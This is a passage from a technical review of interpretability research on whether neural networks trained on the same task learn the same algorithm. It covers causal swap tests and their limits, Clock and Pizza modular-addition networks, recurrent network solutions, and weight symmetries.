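κ₁ and κ₂ measure how far apart two implementations of the same interpretation can be. The remaining terms allow for error: ω for recovering the circuit's values from the activations, δ₁ and δ₂ for the linear relation between each network's activations and its outputs, and Δ for the difference between the two networks' outputs. There is also a lower bound,

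d_interp ≥ (d_repr − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ)/(ρ + 1),

where ρ limits how much a change in the circuit can change the activations. Very different activations therefore imply different interpretations, provided the error terms are small and ρ isn't too large. Similar activations imply similar interpretations only if κ₁ and κ₂ are also small. For a very abstract interpretation, which many dissimilar networks can implement, the upper bound is large however similar the activations are.

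### When hidden activations change but the function doesn't

Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers have long compared systems by the similarity of their internal activity. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out when this is justified for two-layer linear networks, which have hidden activations W₁x and output y = W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activations but not the output, because Q⁻¹ cancels Q.

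Representational similarity analysis, a common comparison method, lists the dot product between the hidden activations for every pair of inputs and correlates the lists from two networks. Suppose a linear network computes W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have hidden activations with a dot product of 0. If we replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the hidden activations become (1, 0) and (1, 1), with a dot product of 1. The network still returns each input unchanged, but its similarity list is different.

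Braun and colleagues moved networks at random through the weight settings that solve a task exactly. The outputs on the training data stayed fixed while the hidden activations drifted, and a linear decoder fitted to the original activations soon failed. They could also choose weights for which the hidden activations, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant. Two networks can also have identical hidden activations but compute different functions from them.

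Keeping the weights small removes most of this freedom. In the 2 × 2 example, the squared weights add up to 4, the smallest possible total, when both matrices are the identity, and to 6 after applying Q. Only rotations and reflections of the hidden activations preserve the minimum. Braun and colleagues prove that the training data fully determine the dot products between hidden activations in any solution with the smallest total squared weight. The same is true of solutions that instead minimise ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², where X contains the training inputs, so that the size of the hidden activations counts rather than the size of the first layer's weights. The two constraints generally lead to different dot products, even between networks that compute the same function.

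A trained network might come close to such a solution if something makes it resistant to small random changes in its weights. Braun and colleagues show that the loss expected under suitably scaled weight noise is lowest exactly when ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² is smallest. Resistance to input noise doesn't have this effect. Neither does good performance on new data, since two networks can generalise equally well with quite different hidden activations.

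The proofs cover only linear networks, but experiments with ReLU networks gave similar results. Braun and colleagues trained networks with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then altered the weights without changing the outputs by rescaling units, duplicating them, or adding units with no outgoing connections. These changes made the networks more sensitive to weight noise. In one network they also reshaped the activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants while preserving the predicted label of every training image.

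Activations can drift without a change of algorithm. A linear alignment map can undo Q, so the networks before and after the drift would count as the same under a swap test with linear maps. Their dot products would still differ, so a low similarity score is poor evidence of a different algorithm unless the solutions being compared satisfy the same constraint. Congruity's linear measure also handles Q, but not every harmless difference. If one network's hidden layer carries information that the task doesn't need, no linear map can recover that information from a network that discarded it.

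### Many algorithms can pass in one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a different problem with causal tests, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They counted the explanations that passed the usual tests perfectly.

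They looked for explanations in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they deleted parts of the network in every possible combination and kept the sub-networks, or circuits, that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they listed every way of reading the activations as a consistent set of logic gates. They found 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or 45,543 readings in total.

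The algorithm-first search started with two ways to compute XOR and looked for groups of units that passed every swap. One algorithm computes "A or B" and "not both" and requires both to be true. The other computes "A but not B" and "B but not A" and requires either to be true. The search found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm. There were 56 XOR formulas small enough for a network of this depth, so searching with all of them could have found more mappings.

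As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't search all of it, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

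These totals exaggerate the problem for comparing algorithms, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different places as two explanations, and two networks can share an algorithm without keeping it in the same units. It matters more that both XOR algorithms passed the test in one network. If someone finds the "A or B" algorithm in one network and the "A but not B" algorithm in another, the networks may still be alike, since each might pass the test for both. Finding one algorithm in both networks also doesn't prove that either network runs only that algorithm. The problem probably arises partly because XOR has only four input combinations, but Méloux and colleagues point out that nobody has shown that it disappears in large models.

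### Flexible maps can fit almost any algorithm

The number of algorithms that pass also depends on the alignment maps. Geiger and colleagues give a small example with four true/false inputs. One system checks whether a₁ = a₂ (B₁) and whether a₃ = a₄ (B₂), then checks whether B₁ and B₂ match. A second system also checks whether a₁ = a₂ (D₁) but never uses the result. It computes the final answer (D₂) from all four inputs in a single step and copies it to the output.

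We can relabel the second system's variables by setting B₁ = D₁ and letting B₂ be true when D₁ = D₂. This relabelling is invertible and turns the second system into the first. To change B₁ while holding B₂ fixed, we have to change D₁ and D₂ together. Since D₂ is the answer, the output changes as it would in the first system, even though the second system never uses D₁.

Sutter and colleagues prove a much more general result. If φ can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task passes the usual swap test in any network that solves the task, provided four other conditions hold. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. Every hidden layer must give a different state for each input, and must have at least one state that leads to each possible output. The algorithm's steps must fit the order of the network's layers. The proof works because a hidden state that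 identifies its input contains everything needed to work out the algorithm's answer, and a complicated enough φ can arrange the states so that every swap leads to that answer.

They also showed that gradient descent can find such maps. In one task, the network must decide whether the answers to "does x₁ equal x₂?" and "does x₃ equal x₄?" are the same. The algorithm that computes both comparisons fitted well in early layers and much worse in the third when the maps were linear, but it fitted almost perfectly in all three layers when they were non-linear. In untrained networks with random weights, the most complex map still reached an accuracy above 80%.

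On the John-and-Mary task, the maps achieved perfect scores in untrained Pythia language models. They also aligned the algorithm with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task. A 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect scores at every stage, including before training. The maps therefore weren't measuring an algorithm the model had learned.

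Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a language model with an extra unit that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female. The unit has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the output. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the unit and this direction into one coordinate. Swapping that coordinate between "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" changes "is" to "are", making it look as if the model chose verbs by the subject's gender. The paper proves that an invertible linear map can do this whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another steers the output. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

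The same thing can happen with a plausible algorithm. When adding 27 and 64, a model might store a "carry the one" variable, as people do on paper. If so, replacing it with the value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier work using rotations had failed to find this variable in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. A slightly more flexible linear map produced the expected changes. But when the researchers removed the two directions that the map had found, the model's accuracy on two-digit addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random directions left it at 99.12% on average. So the model doesn't seem to need the supposed carry variable, though this test isn't conclusive because language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

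### Stricter tests or more modest claims

One response is to restrict the maps. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't establish where in the network each variable is. Constructive abstraction does, because it gives each variable its own block of units. This restriction would rule out the coordinates that made B appear to run A's algorithm, but it would also miss any variable that a network spreads across overlapping groups of units. It still doesn't guarantee a single answer, because the XOR networks passed with mappings to groups of whole units.

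Méloux and colleagues also found that preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out in their networks. They think full causal abstraction could do better than the usual swap tests, because it requires an account of all the network's states and a causal reason for leaving out any component. The carry experiment shows the value of such a check, since the swaps alone supported the algorithm, and doubt arose only after the researchers removed the directions and found that the network still added almost as well.

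The complexity of the map can also be informative. As the 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained, progressively simpler maps were enough to align it with the algorithm, and linear maps came close only at the end. Training evidently changed something that the eight-layer map couldn't detect. Sutter and colleagues also note that their theorem proves only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues likewise think the choice of which maps to allow is best studied together with generalisation and prediction. Testing on new inputs isn't enough by itself, since untrained networks' scores already came from held-out examples. Running the same search on an untrained network gives a baseline, and if the trained network scores no higher, its score is no evidence of a learned algorithm.

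Circuits and interpretations don't pair off one to one, so matching a single circuit with a single interpretation shows little about whether two networks run the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva therefore compare whole families of implementations, which doesn't require choosing a single correct description of either network. The comparison still needs a limit on the allowed maps, because without one, every network that gives the right outputs could count as an implementation of every algorithm for the task.

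Méloux and colleagues describe a more modest, pragmatic view, on which an explanation doesn't have to be unique and is good enough if it predicts what the network will do and helps people control it. They compare this to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions describe the world differently but predict the same results. The issue had already come up in a dispute about distributed alignment search. Makelov and colleagues objected that the method's interventions could activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent how the network works. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the resulting explanations still allowed prediction and control.

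*Parasite Features* rejects part of this defence, arguing that an explanation can predict the effects of interventions and still misdescribe the network. In practice, this matters for interventions that haven't been tested. Someone can use the carry direction to steer the model's answer from 91 to 81 whether or not the model normally uses that direction. But if the model doesn't normally use it, the explanation would mislead anyone trying to predict what happens when the direction is removed.

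On the pragmatic view, two networks run the same algorithm for a given purpose if one explanation makes good enough predictions about both. The purpose therefore has to specify the kind of change whose effects we want to predict. Swap tests change activations but not weights, so the algorithm y = P + N predicts the same results for A and A′ after every swap. It doesn't predict that the two networks will respond differently to further training.

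## Do networks trained on the same task find the same algorithm?

Modular addition has become the standard test case for this question. The task is to add two whole numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p, as on a clock, where p is 12 and 9 + 5 gives 2. With p = 59 there are only 59² = 3,481 possible questions, so researchers can run a network on all of them. Many networks answer every question correctly, so any remaining difference between them is in how they compute the answers.

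### Adding numbers by adding angles

*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found that a small transformer does modular addition by turning numbers into angles.

1. Choose a whole number k, called a frequency, and place each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/p. The network stores the coordinates of that point, cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p).
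2. Add the angles of a and b, using the identities cos(x + y) = cos x·cos y − sin x·sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x·cos y + cos x·sin y.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), and return the answer with the highest score.

On a clock with k = 1, the number 9 sits at 270° and 5 at 150°. The angles add up to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2. The score for 2 is cos 0° = 1, while its neighbours 1 and 3 each score cos 30°, or about 0.87.

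The gap between the scores of the correct answer and the best wrong answer shrinks as p grows. For p = 59, a single frequency gives the correct answer a score of 1 and the best wrong answer 0.994, so a little noise could change the result. Adding the scores from several frequencies helps, because a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency usually scores much lower at another. With frequencies 3, 17 and 44, the correct answer scores 3 and the best wrong answer about 1.94. Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight frequencies in their networks. The frequencies are constants of the algorithm, but the method doesn't determine their values, which vary between training runs.

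### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this method the Clock and found a second one. They trained transformers on 80% of the questions for p = 59 and kept only the models that answered all the remaining questions correctly. Some had standard attention, which adjusts how much information the transformer takes from each input. Others had constant attention, which always takes the same amount from both.

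The difference matters because the Clock has to multiply the coordinates of a by those of b. Standard attention can do this because it multiplies information from the inputs by weights that also depend on the inputs. Networks with constant attention can only add the two sets of coordinates before the ReLU layer.

These networks place the numbers on circles too, but then take the midpoint between a and b. Write w for 2πk/p. The midpoint has coordinates

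cos(w(a − b)/2)·cos(w(a + b)/2) and cos(w(a − b)/2)·sin(w(a + b)/2).

It therefore lies on a line through the centre that depends only on the sum a + b. Each answer has its own line, and the regions nearest to each line look like slices of pizza, which gives the method its name. The line's angle is only half of w(a + b), so the network still has to double it. It can do so approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The match is exact when t is a multiple of 45°, and at 22.5° the formula gives 0.54 instead of 0.71. Relu units can compute absolute values easily, as network A does. The resulting score for answer c is

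|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the Clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. The extra factor is a weakness because it is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite, as are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. No two numbers are exactly opposite when p = 59, but for the worst pairs the midpoint's distance from the centre is less than 3% of the radius. Using several circles reduces the problem, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle may not be on the others.

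Zhong and colleagues turned these differences into two measurements. *Gradient symmetricity* compares how the score for an answer responds to small changes in the stored coordinates of a and of b. In a Pizza network only the sum of the coordinates matters, so the two responses are the same. In a Clock network the response to a change in a depends on where b is, and the two responses generally differ. The measure is the average cosine similarity between the two sets of responses, which is 1 when they always point in the same direction.

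*Distance irrelevance* measures how little the network's score for the correct answer depends on the difference a − b. It is the standard deviation of this score among pairs with the same difference, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation among all pairs. If the score depends only on a − b, as in an ideal Pizza, the result is 0. Typical values are 0 to 0.4 for Pizza and 0.4 to 1 for Clock.

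| Measurement | Constant attention (Pizza) | Standard attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.994 | 0.334 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the six main embedding directions | 91.4% | 100% |

The last row comes from an experiment in which Zhong and colleagues cut down the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each input. Each circle takes up two directions, so six directions are enough for three circles. When the embeddings were reduced to a single circle, the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero for certain values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. The standard network's accuracy didn't depend on a − b. When the researchers fitted both formulas to the constant-attention network's scores, one circle at a time, Pizza explained about 99% of the variance and Clock about 75%.

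### Architecture shifts the outcome

To find out what determines which method a network learns, Zhong and colleagues mixed constant and standard attention in proportions set by an attention rate α, where 0 means fully constant and 1 means fully standard. In one-layer transformers of width 128 (the number of values that represent each input), low rates mostly led to Pizza and high rates to Clock, with a clear transition between them. When they also varied the width from 32 to 512, wider networks needed a higher attention rate to learn Clock. They attribute this to extra width making the linear layers more capable while doing less for attention, which still only supplies single numbers to multiply by.

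The architecture makes one method more likely but doesn't guarantee it. After several tries at width 1,024, a network with full standard attention learned the Pizza algorithm, with a gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. Zhong and colleagues suggest that networks near the transition may be hybrids that use some circles as Clocks and others as Pizzas.

The contrast between Clock and Pizza describes a minority of the networks Zhong and colleagues trained, because both methods need circular embeddings and most of the networks didn't have clear ones. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed their test for circularity, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers did. The test is strict, requiring the four main directions of the embedding to match pure waves almost perfectly, so some of the excluded networks may have used imperfect circles. Others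 had embeddings arranged along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left their algorithms for later work. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless describes circular embeddings as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, including Zhong and colleagues' study.

### One abstract algorithm?

The case for a shared algorithm starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem. When p is a product of numbers, no two of which share a factor greater than 1, the remainders on division by those numbers determine any answer from 0 to p − 1. For example, when p = 15, an answer that leaves remainder 2 on division by 3 must be 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14. If it also leaves remainder 4 on division by 5, as only 4, 9 and 14 do, it must be 14.

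A prime such as 59 can't be split up in this way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that networks follow an approximate version instead. A hidden unit tuned to one frequency responds most strongly when the answer belongs to a group of numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle. The paper calls such a group an approximate coset, by analogy with an ordinary coset such as 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14, whose members all leave remainder 2 when divided by 3. Each frequency favours a different group of answers, and only the correct answer scores highly at every frequency.

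A theorem in the paper estimates how many frequencies this takes. If they are chosen at random, then with probability at least ρ the correct score beats every wrong one by more than δm, where m is the number of frequencies, provided that

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough for p = 59, seven for p = 590 and nine for p = 5,900. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of p, both in Clock and Pizza transformers and in networks without attention.

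The paper's broadest evidence comes from fitting waves to individual hidden units in networks with one to four layers. In the first layer, the input to nearly every unit was close to a wave in a plus a wave in b. Replacing the units with these fitted waves preserved accuracy over a wide range of training settings. In deeper layers of transformers, the fits also needed waves in a + b.

However, the paper's proof points out that any unit that computes a wave responds to an approximate coset, so finding approximate cosets adds little once we know that the units compute waves. With p = 66, which is not prime, the networks favoured frequencies that produce exact cosets, and this is better evidence of something like the Chinese Remainder Theorem. One-layer networks without attention or learned embeddings are an exception to the small number of frequencies. They use about p/2, and adding either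 a layer or a learned embedding reduces this to a handful. The paper leaves open why this happens and whether these one-layer networks learn something significantly different.

A follow-up from the same group makes a stronger claim. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that Clock and Pizza networks use the same algorithm even at a finer level of detail. Their model of a first-layer unit's input is

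cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where φ and ψ, called phases, shift the two waves. If φ and ψ are equal in every unit, then two numbers determine the inputs to all units with the same frequency: cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. These are the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, doubled, and as a and b vary they fill a disc. If the phases are independent, it takes four numbers, and the points lie on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Neither case gives the Clock's circle.

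Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded one Clock and one Pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues. In both, two directions explained over 99% of the variation in the inputs to the units examined, and the points formed a disc. A network that joined the embeddings of a and b end to end, instead of adding them, needed four directions, and its points formed a torus. The researchers then trained hundreds of networks and compared the phases using maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that is zero when they are the same. The distance between the standard and constant-attention networks was 0.034, while both were at least 0.17 from the networks with joined embeddings.

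They also repeated Zhong and colleagues' two measurements and found that neither always separates individual transformers of the two kinds, although the groups still differed. The distance between the groups was 0.21 for distance irrelevance and 0.78 for gradient symmetricity, which the paper's table labels a "very strong difference". Some units in the standard transformers also contained a wave in a + b, which requires multiplication, and the paper describes attention as a weak source of it. So the Clock networks seem to compute their answers mostly in the same way as the Pizza networks, with some contribution from attention.

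Much of the evidence on the two sides is compatible. A disc describes the values that enter the first hidden layer, while distance irrelevance describes the final scores, and networks with similar early values can process them differently later. If the algorithm is "put the numbers on circles, narrow down the answer with each circle, and combine the results", then Clock and Pizza are two ways of carrying it out. They may be different algorithms if the description includes how a network combines a and b on each circle. Only this finer description predicts that a Pizza network reduced to one circle will fail for particular values of a − b. Predicting the effects of damaging a network requires that detail, but the coarse description is enough for estimating how many frequencies a network will use.

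### Disagreement over networks that combine permutations

A similar dispute arose over a more general task. A permutation is a way of rearranging objects, and doing one permutation after another gives another permutation. Permutations form a group, which is a mathematical system where any two elements combine to give an element of the same system and every element can be undone. The numbers from 0 to p − 1 also form a group under addition modulo p.

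Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks learn all such tasks in essentially the same way. The network represents each element a as a matrix ρ(a), so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. It multiplies ρ(a) by ρ(b) and scores each candidate answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the trace is 2·cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), twice the score in Nanda's angle method.

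In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine permutations and inferred that they use a different algorithm. In their account, hidden units respond to whether a permutation belongs to a particular coset. For five objects, one coset contains all the permutations that send object 1 to position 3. To test whether "b, then a" belongs to this coset, a network can check whether b sends object 1 to some position j and a sends whatever is in position j to position 3. With enough such checks, the network can identify the combined permutation.

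*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* treats this result as a refutation of the matrix account, but the two accounts are mathematically close. We can write a permutation a as a table A in which Aᵢⱼ is 1 if a sends whatever is in position j to position i, and 0 otherwise. The rule for multiplying two such tables gives

(AB)₃₁ = A₃₁B₁₁ + A₃₂B₂₁ + A₃₃B₃₁ + A₃₄B₄₁ + A₃₅B₅₁.

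Each term is one of the coset checks just described. A unit that responds to a coset could therefore be doing part of a matrix multiplication, so observing such units doesn't by itself rule out the matrix account. But the accounts differ about the intermediate quantities, so an experiment on the hidden units could still favour one of them.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried to settle the matter with proofs in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. An explanation that captures how a network works should help to prove that the network is accurate without running it on every input. Using their own explanation, which draws on both earlier ones, they proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on permutations of five objects, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. They couldn't obtain useful guarantees from the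 earlier explanations alone, which is good evidence that those explanations left something out. The networks without a strong guarantee may still use the same algorithm, since a proof can fail because its bounds are too loose.

### A few types of solution in recurrent networks

Researchers can compare recurrent networks by following how their internal states change over time. The smallest example in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* has two units and four weights. Its state starts at (1, 0) and has to be at (0, 1) ten time units later. The researchers trained 10,000 such networks from random initial weights and found qualitatively different solutions. The state may settle near the target, keep circling through that area, or pass the target once and then decay to zero. The loss measures only where the state is at time ten, so it doesn't distinguish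 between these solutions.

The study then trained networks with 20 to 50 hidden units on three tasks from neuroscience, with 400 networks per task. In one task, the network receives a "ready" pulse, followed 20 to 50 steps later by a "set" pulse, and must produce a "go" pulse after the same interval has passed again. One network used a single countdown for both waits. The ready pulse started the countdown, and the set pulse moved the network's state back to an earlier point in it. If the set pulse never came, the countdown ran out and the network produced "go" anyway. In another network, the state went round a loop until the set pulse moved it to a separate region for the second wait. Both networks did the task well during training.

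In a second task, the network had to remember the size of one pulse and compare it with the size of a later one. Some networks stored the size as a nearly constant state and others as an oscillation. In an oscillating network, the output itself began to oscillate when the pulses were larger and the delays longer than in training.

To count the kinds of solution, they reduced each network to a graph. Each node stands for a set of internal states with the same output and the same possible pasts and futures, and each arrow shows which node the network moves to next, either spontaneously or after an input. The 400 networks trained on each task produced only a few different graphs, with four main types for the ready–set–go task. The exact number depends on how readily the method merges similar states, but the differences between types were real, because they matched differences in behaviour on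 unfamiliar inputs.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) had found more uniformity among thousands of trained recurrent networks. The geometry of the networks' activity varied with the architecture, but the underlying dynamics were largely the same. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* attributes the difference from its own results to the choice of tasks and to its use of unexpected inputs. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) trained 20 networks to switch between four rhythms and found only partial agreement. A separate population of units produced the slowest rhythm in every run, but how the networks switched between a given pair of rhythms varied between runs.

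Networks may also reach the same solution because of how they were trained rather than because the task requires it. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes training new networks with a penalty for activity that can be predicted linearly from that of earlier networks. The new networks still learned standard neuroscience tasks, but instead of storing information in the usual fixed or slowly changing states, they tended to store it in constantly changing patterns of activity. Some did better than ordinary networks on difficult unfamiliar conditions.

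### Why harder tasks align dynamics but spread weights

Huang and colleagues studied what makes recurrent networks trained on the same task more or less alike. They used four tasks: storing binary values, comparing two inputs separated by a delay, generating sine waves, and tracking a position from information about movement. They made the tasks harder by adding input and output channels, lengthening the delay, or requiring the network to output additional quantities. On every task, networks trained on harder versions had more similar dynamics and behaved more alike on unfamiliar sequences, but their weights differed more.

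The greater similarity fits an idea called the contravariance principle. An easy task can be solved in many ways, and each added requirement rules some of them out. A network that stores one binary value can arrange its internal states in more ways than one that must store several without mixing them up.

The greater spread in weights has two proposed explanations. One is that harder tasks move networks further from their random starting weights. A network can sometimes solve an easy task using features it had by chance at the start, changing its weights only slightly, which researchers call lazy learning. A harder task requires it to learn new features, which changes its weights more, so networks that start with different weights can end up further apart.

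Huang and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the amount of feature learning while keeping the task the same. They divided the network's output by a factor γ, with larger values making the hidden units change more during training. Stronger feature learning again made the dynamics more alike and the weights less alike, which supports the explanation. But it made behaviour on unfamiliar sequences less alike, whereas harder tasks had made it more alike, so feature learning can't account for every effect of a harder task. Huang and colleagues suspect that strong feature learning fits the network too closely to the training task.

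The other explanation, which Huang and colleagues offer as a hypothesis, is that a training method must be able to adjust the weights in more independent directions to find a solution to a harder task. Each solution would then be a thinner slice of a larger space, and the slices would lie further apart. Part of the measured spread could also come from symmetries, such as sign reversals, that their measure of distance between weights doesn't correct for.

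Networks sometimes become more alike in both weights and dynamics. At a fixed strength of feature learning, wider networks were more alike in behaviour, dynamics and weights. Penalties that push weights towards zero, and penalties that restrict activity to a few patterns, also made networks more alike in all three ways.

### The same picture from differently organised networks

Ordinary training produced every network in these comparisons. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) instead compares two ways of making a network. Each of its networks represents one picture, taking the coordinates of a point and returning the colour there, so running it on every point produces the whole picture. Plotting a hidden unit's value at every point also gives a picture of that unit, which makes the network's internal organisation unusually easy to inspect.

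One set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by repeatedly choosing their favourites from random variations. Researchers then used SGD to train networks with the same architecture to reproduce some of these images, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple. The outputs looked the same, but the hidden units were very different. In the evolved skull network, units formed recognisable, symmetrical parts of the image, and changing a single weight could open or close the mouth. In the SGD network, most units showed irregular patterns, and changing one weight tended to distort the whole picture.

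Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network computes one regularity, such as left–right symmetry, in several disconnected pieces. It is entangled because features that should be independent affect each other. They propose that large models may have the same problem, which could harm generalisation, creativity and further learning.

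The comparison shows that two networks can draw the same picture and still respond very differently to changes in their weights. It is much weaker evidence that SGD usually produces disorganised networks. Training on one fixed image doesn't push a network to represent the mouth separately, because the mouth never appears in a different position. A language model is trained on the same words and facts in many contexts, which might lead it to represent them separately.

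The networks also differed in more than their training method. The evolved networks produced a long series of other images first, and people chose which images to keep without aiming for a skull. Training with SGD on a similar series might produce better organisation, and evolving networks directly towards the finished skull might produce worse organisation. The contrast in the hidden units also rests partly on visual judgement of a small number of pictures, and a network could store a feature cleanly across several units even if each one looks irregular.

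Gradient-based training does not always lead to disorder. On modular addition, where the training data contain thousands of examples of a single rule, it can produce embeddings that form almost perfect circles.

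## How can one algorithm be written in different parameter values?

Two networks can both add numbers by placing them on circles and still have different weights. This can happen in three ways. Symmetries change the weights without changing the output. A network may also have more units than its function needs, so it can divide the work among them in different ways. And an algorithm may have constants, such as the frequencies of the circles, that can take many values.

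### Reordering, rescaling and reversing units

The order in which a network lists its hidden units makes no difference to its output. Let W₁ and b₁ hold the incoming weights and biases of a hidden layer (a bias is a number added before the relu), and let W₂ hold the outgoing weights. A permutation matrix P reorders the units as follows:

W₁ → PW₁, b₁ → Pb₁, W₂ → W₂P⁻¹.

A layer of n units has n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 possible orders, which is 6 for three units and 3,628,800 for ten. Two layers of ten units can be reordered independently, which gives about 13 trillion combinations.

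Relu units also allow rescaling. If M is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers, one for each unit, the change is

W₁ → MW₁, b₁ → Mb₁, W₂ → W₂M⁻¹.

Network A from the |x| example becomes A′ when M has the entries 2 and 1. Each unit has its own factor, so the weights of a ten-unit layer can move in ten independent directions without changing the function. The factors must be positive because relu(−z) isn't equal to −relu(z).

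Tanh units allow sign reversal, unlike relu units, but not rescaling. A layer of n different tanh units therefore has 2ⁿ·n! equivalent settings, which is 48 for three units and about 3.7 billion for ten. These settings are isolated points, whereas the equivalent settings of a relu network form continuous families. Sussmann proved in 1992 that a tanh network with one hidden layer and no redundant units has no other equivalent settings with the same number of units (cited in Farrugia-Roberts, 2023, *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*).

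### Invertible changes inside attention heads

Transformers have a larger set of symmetries in their attention heads. Let X be a matrix with one row for each token. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives the standard formula for an attention layer, which in shorter notation is

Σᵢ softmax(XQᵢ(XKᵢ)ᵀ/√d)·XVᵢOᵢ.

Here i runs over the heads, d is the width of a head, and softmax turns each row of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The matrices Q and K determine how much each token takes from the others, while V and O determine what it takes. The layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so the order of the heads doesn't matter.

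Within a head, the weights affect the output only through the products QKᵀ and VO. For any invertible d × d matrices S and T, the following change preserves both products:

Q → QS, K → K(S⁻¹)ᵀ, V → VT, O → T⁻¹O.

A relu unit can only be rescaled, because the relu acts on each unit separately. No nonlinearity sits between Q and K, so S can mix all the coordinates of a head. S and T each contain d² free numbers, where d is the head's width, so a head of width 64 has 8,192 directions in parameter space that leave its function unchanged.

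According to *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026), these changes and the reordering of heads account for all equivalent settings of an attention layer, apart from a negligible set of exceptions. One condition is that no two heads have the same product QKᵀ. Two heads with the same QKᵀ would take information from the same tokens in the same proportions, so their combined output would depend only on the sum of their VO products, and many different pairs of VO products have the same sum.

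Some architectures have fewer symmetries. In grouped-query attention, each head in a group has its own Q, but the group shares one K and one V. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that S and T must then be the same for every head in a group. With 32 heads of width 128 in eight groups, this reduces the number of free directions from about 1,049,000 to 262,000. Rotary position embeddings, which rotate the queries XQ and keys XK by angles that depend on each token's position, restrict S further. The rotations come between Q and K, so S cancels only if applying it before or after a rotation gives the same result.

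### Can a function determine its weights?

Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, proved that for some relu networks, reordering and rescaling are the only ways to change the weights without changing the function. At least one such network exists in every architecture with a single output, at least two units in every hidden layer, and no hidden layer wider than the layer before it, counting the input as a layer. The result assumes that the inputs fill a bounded open region.

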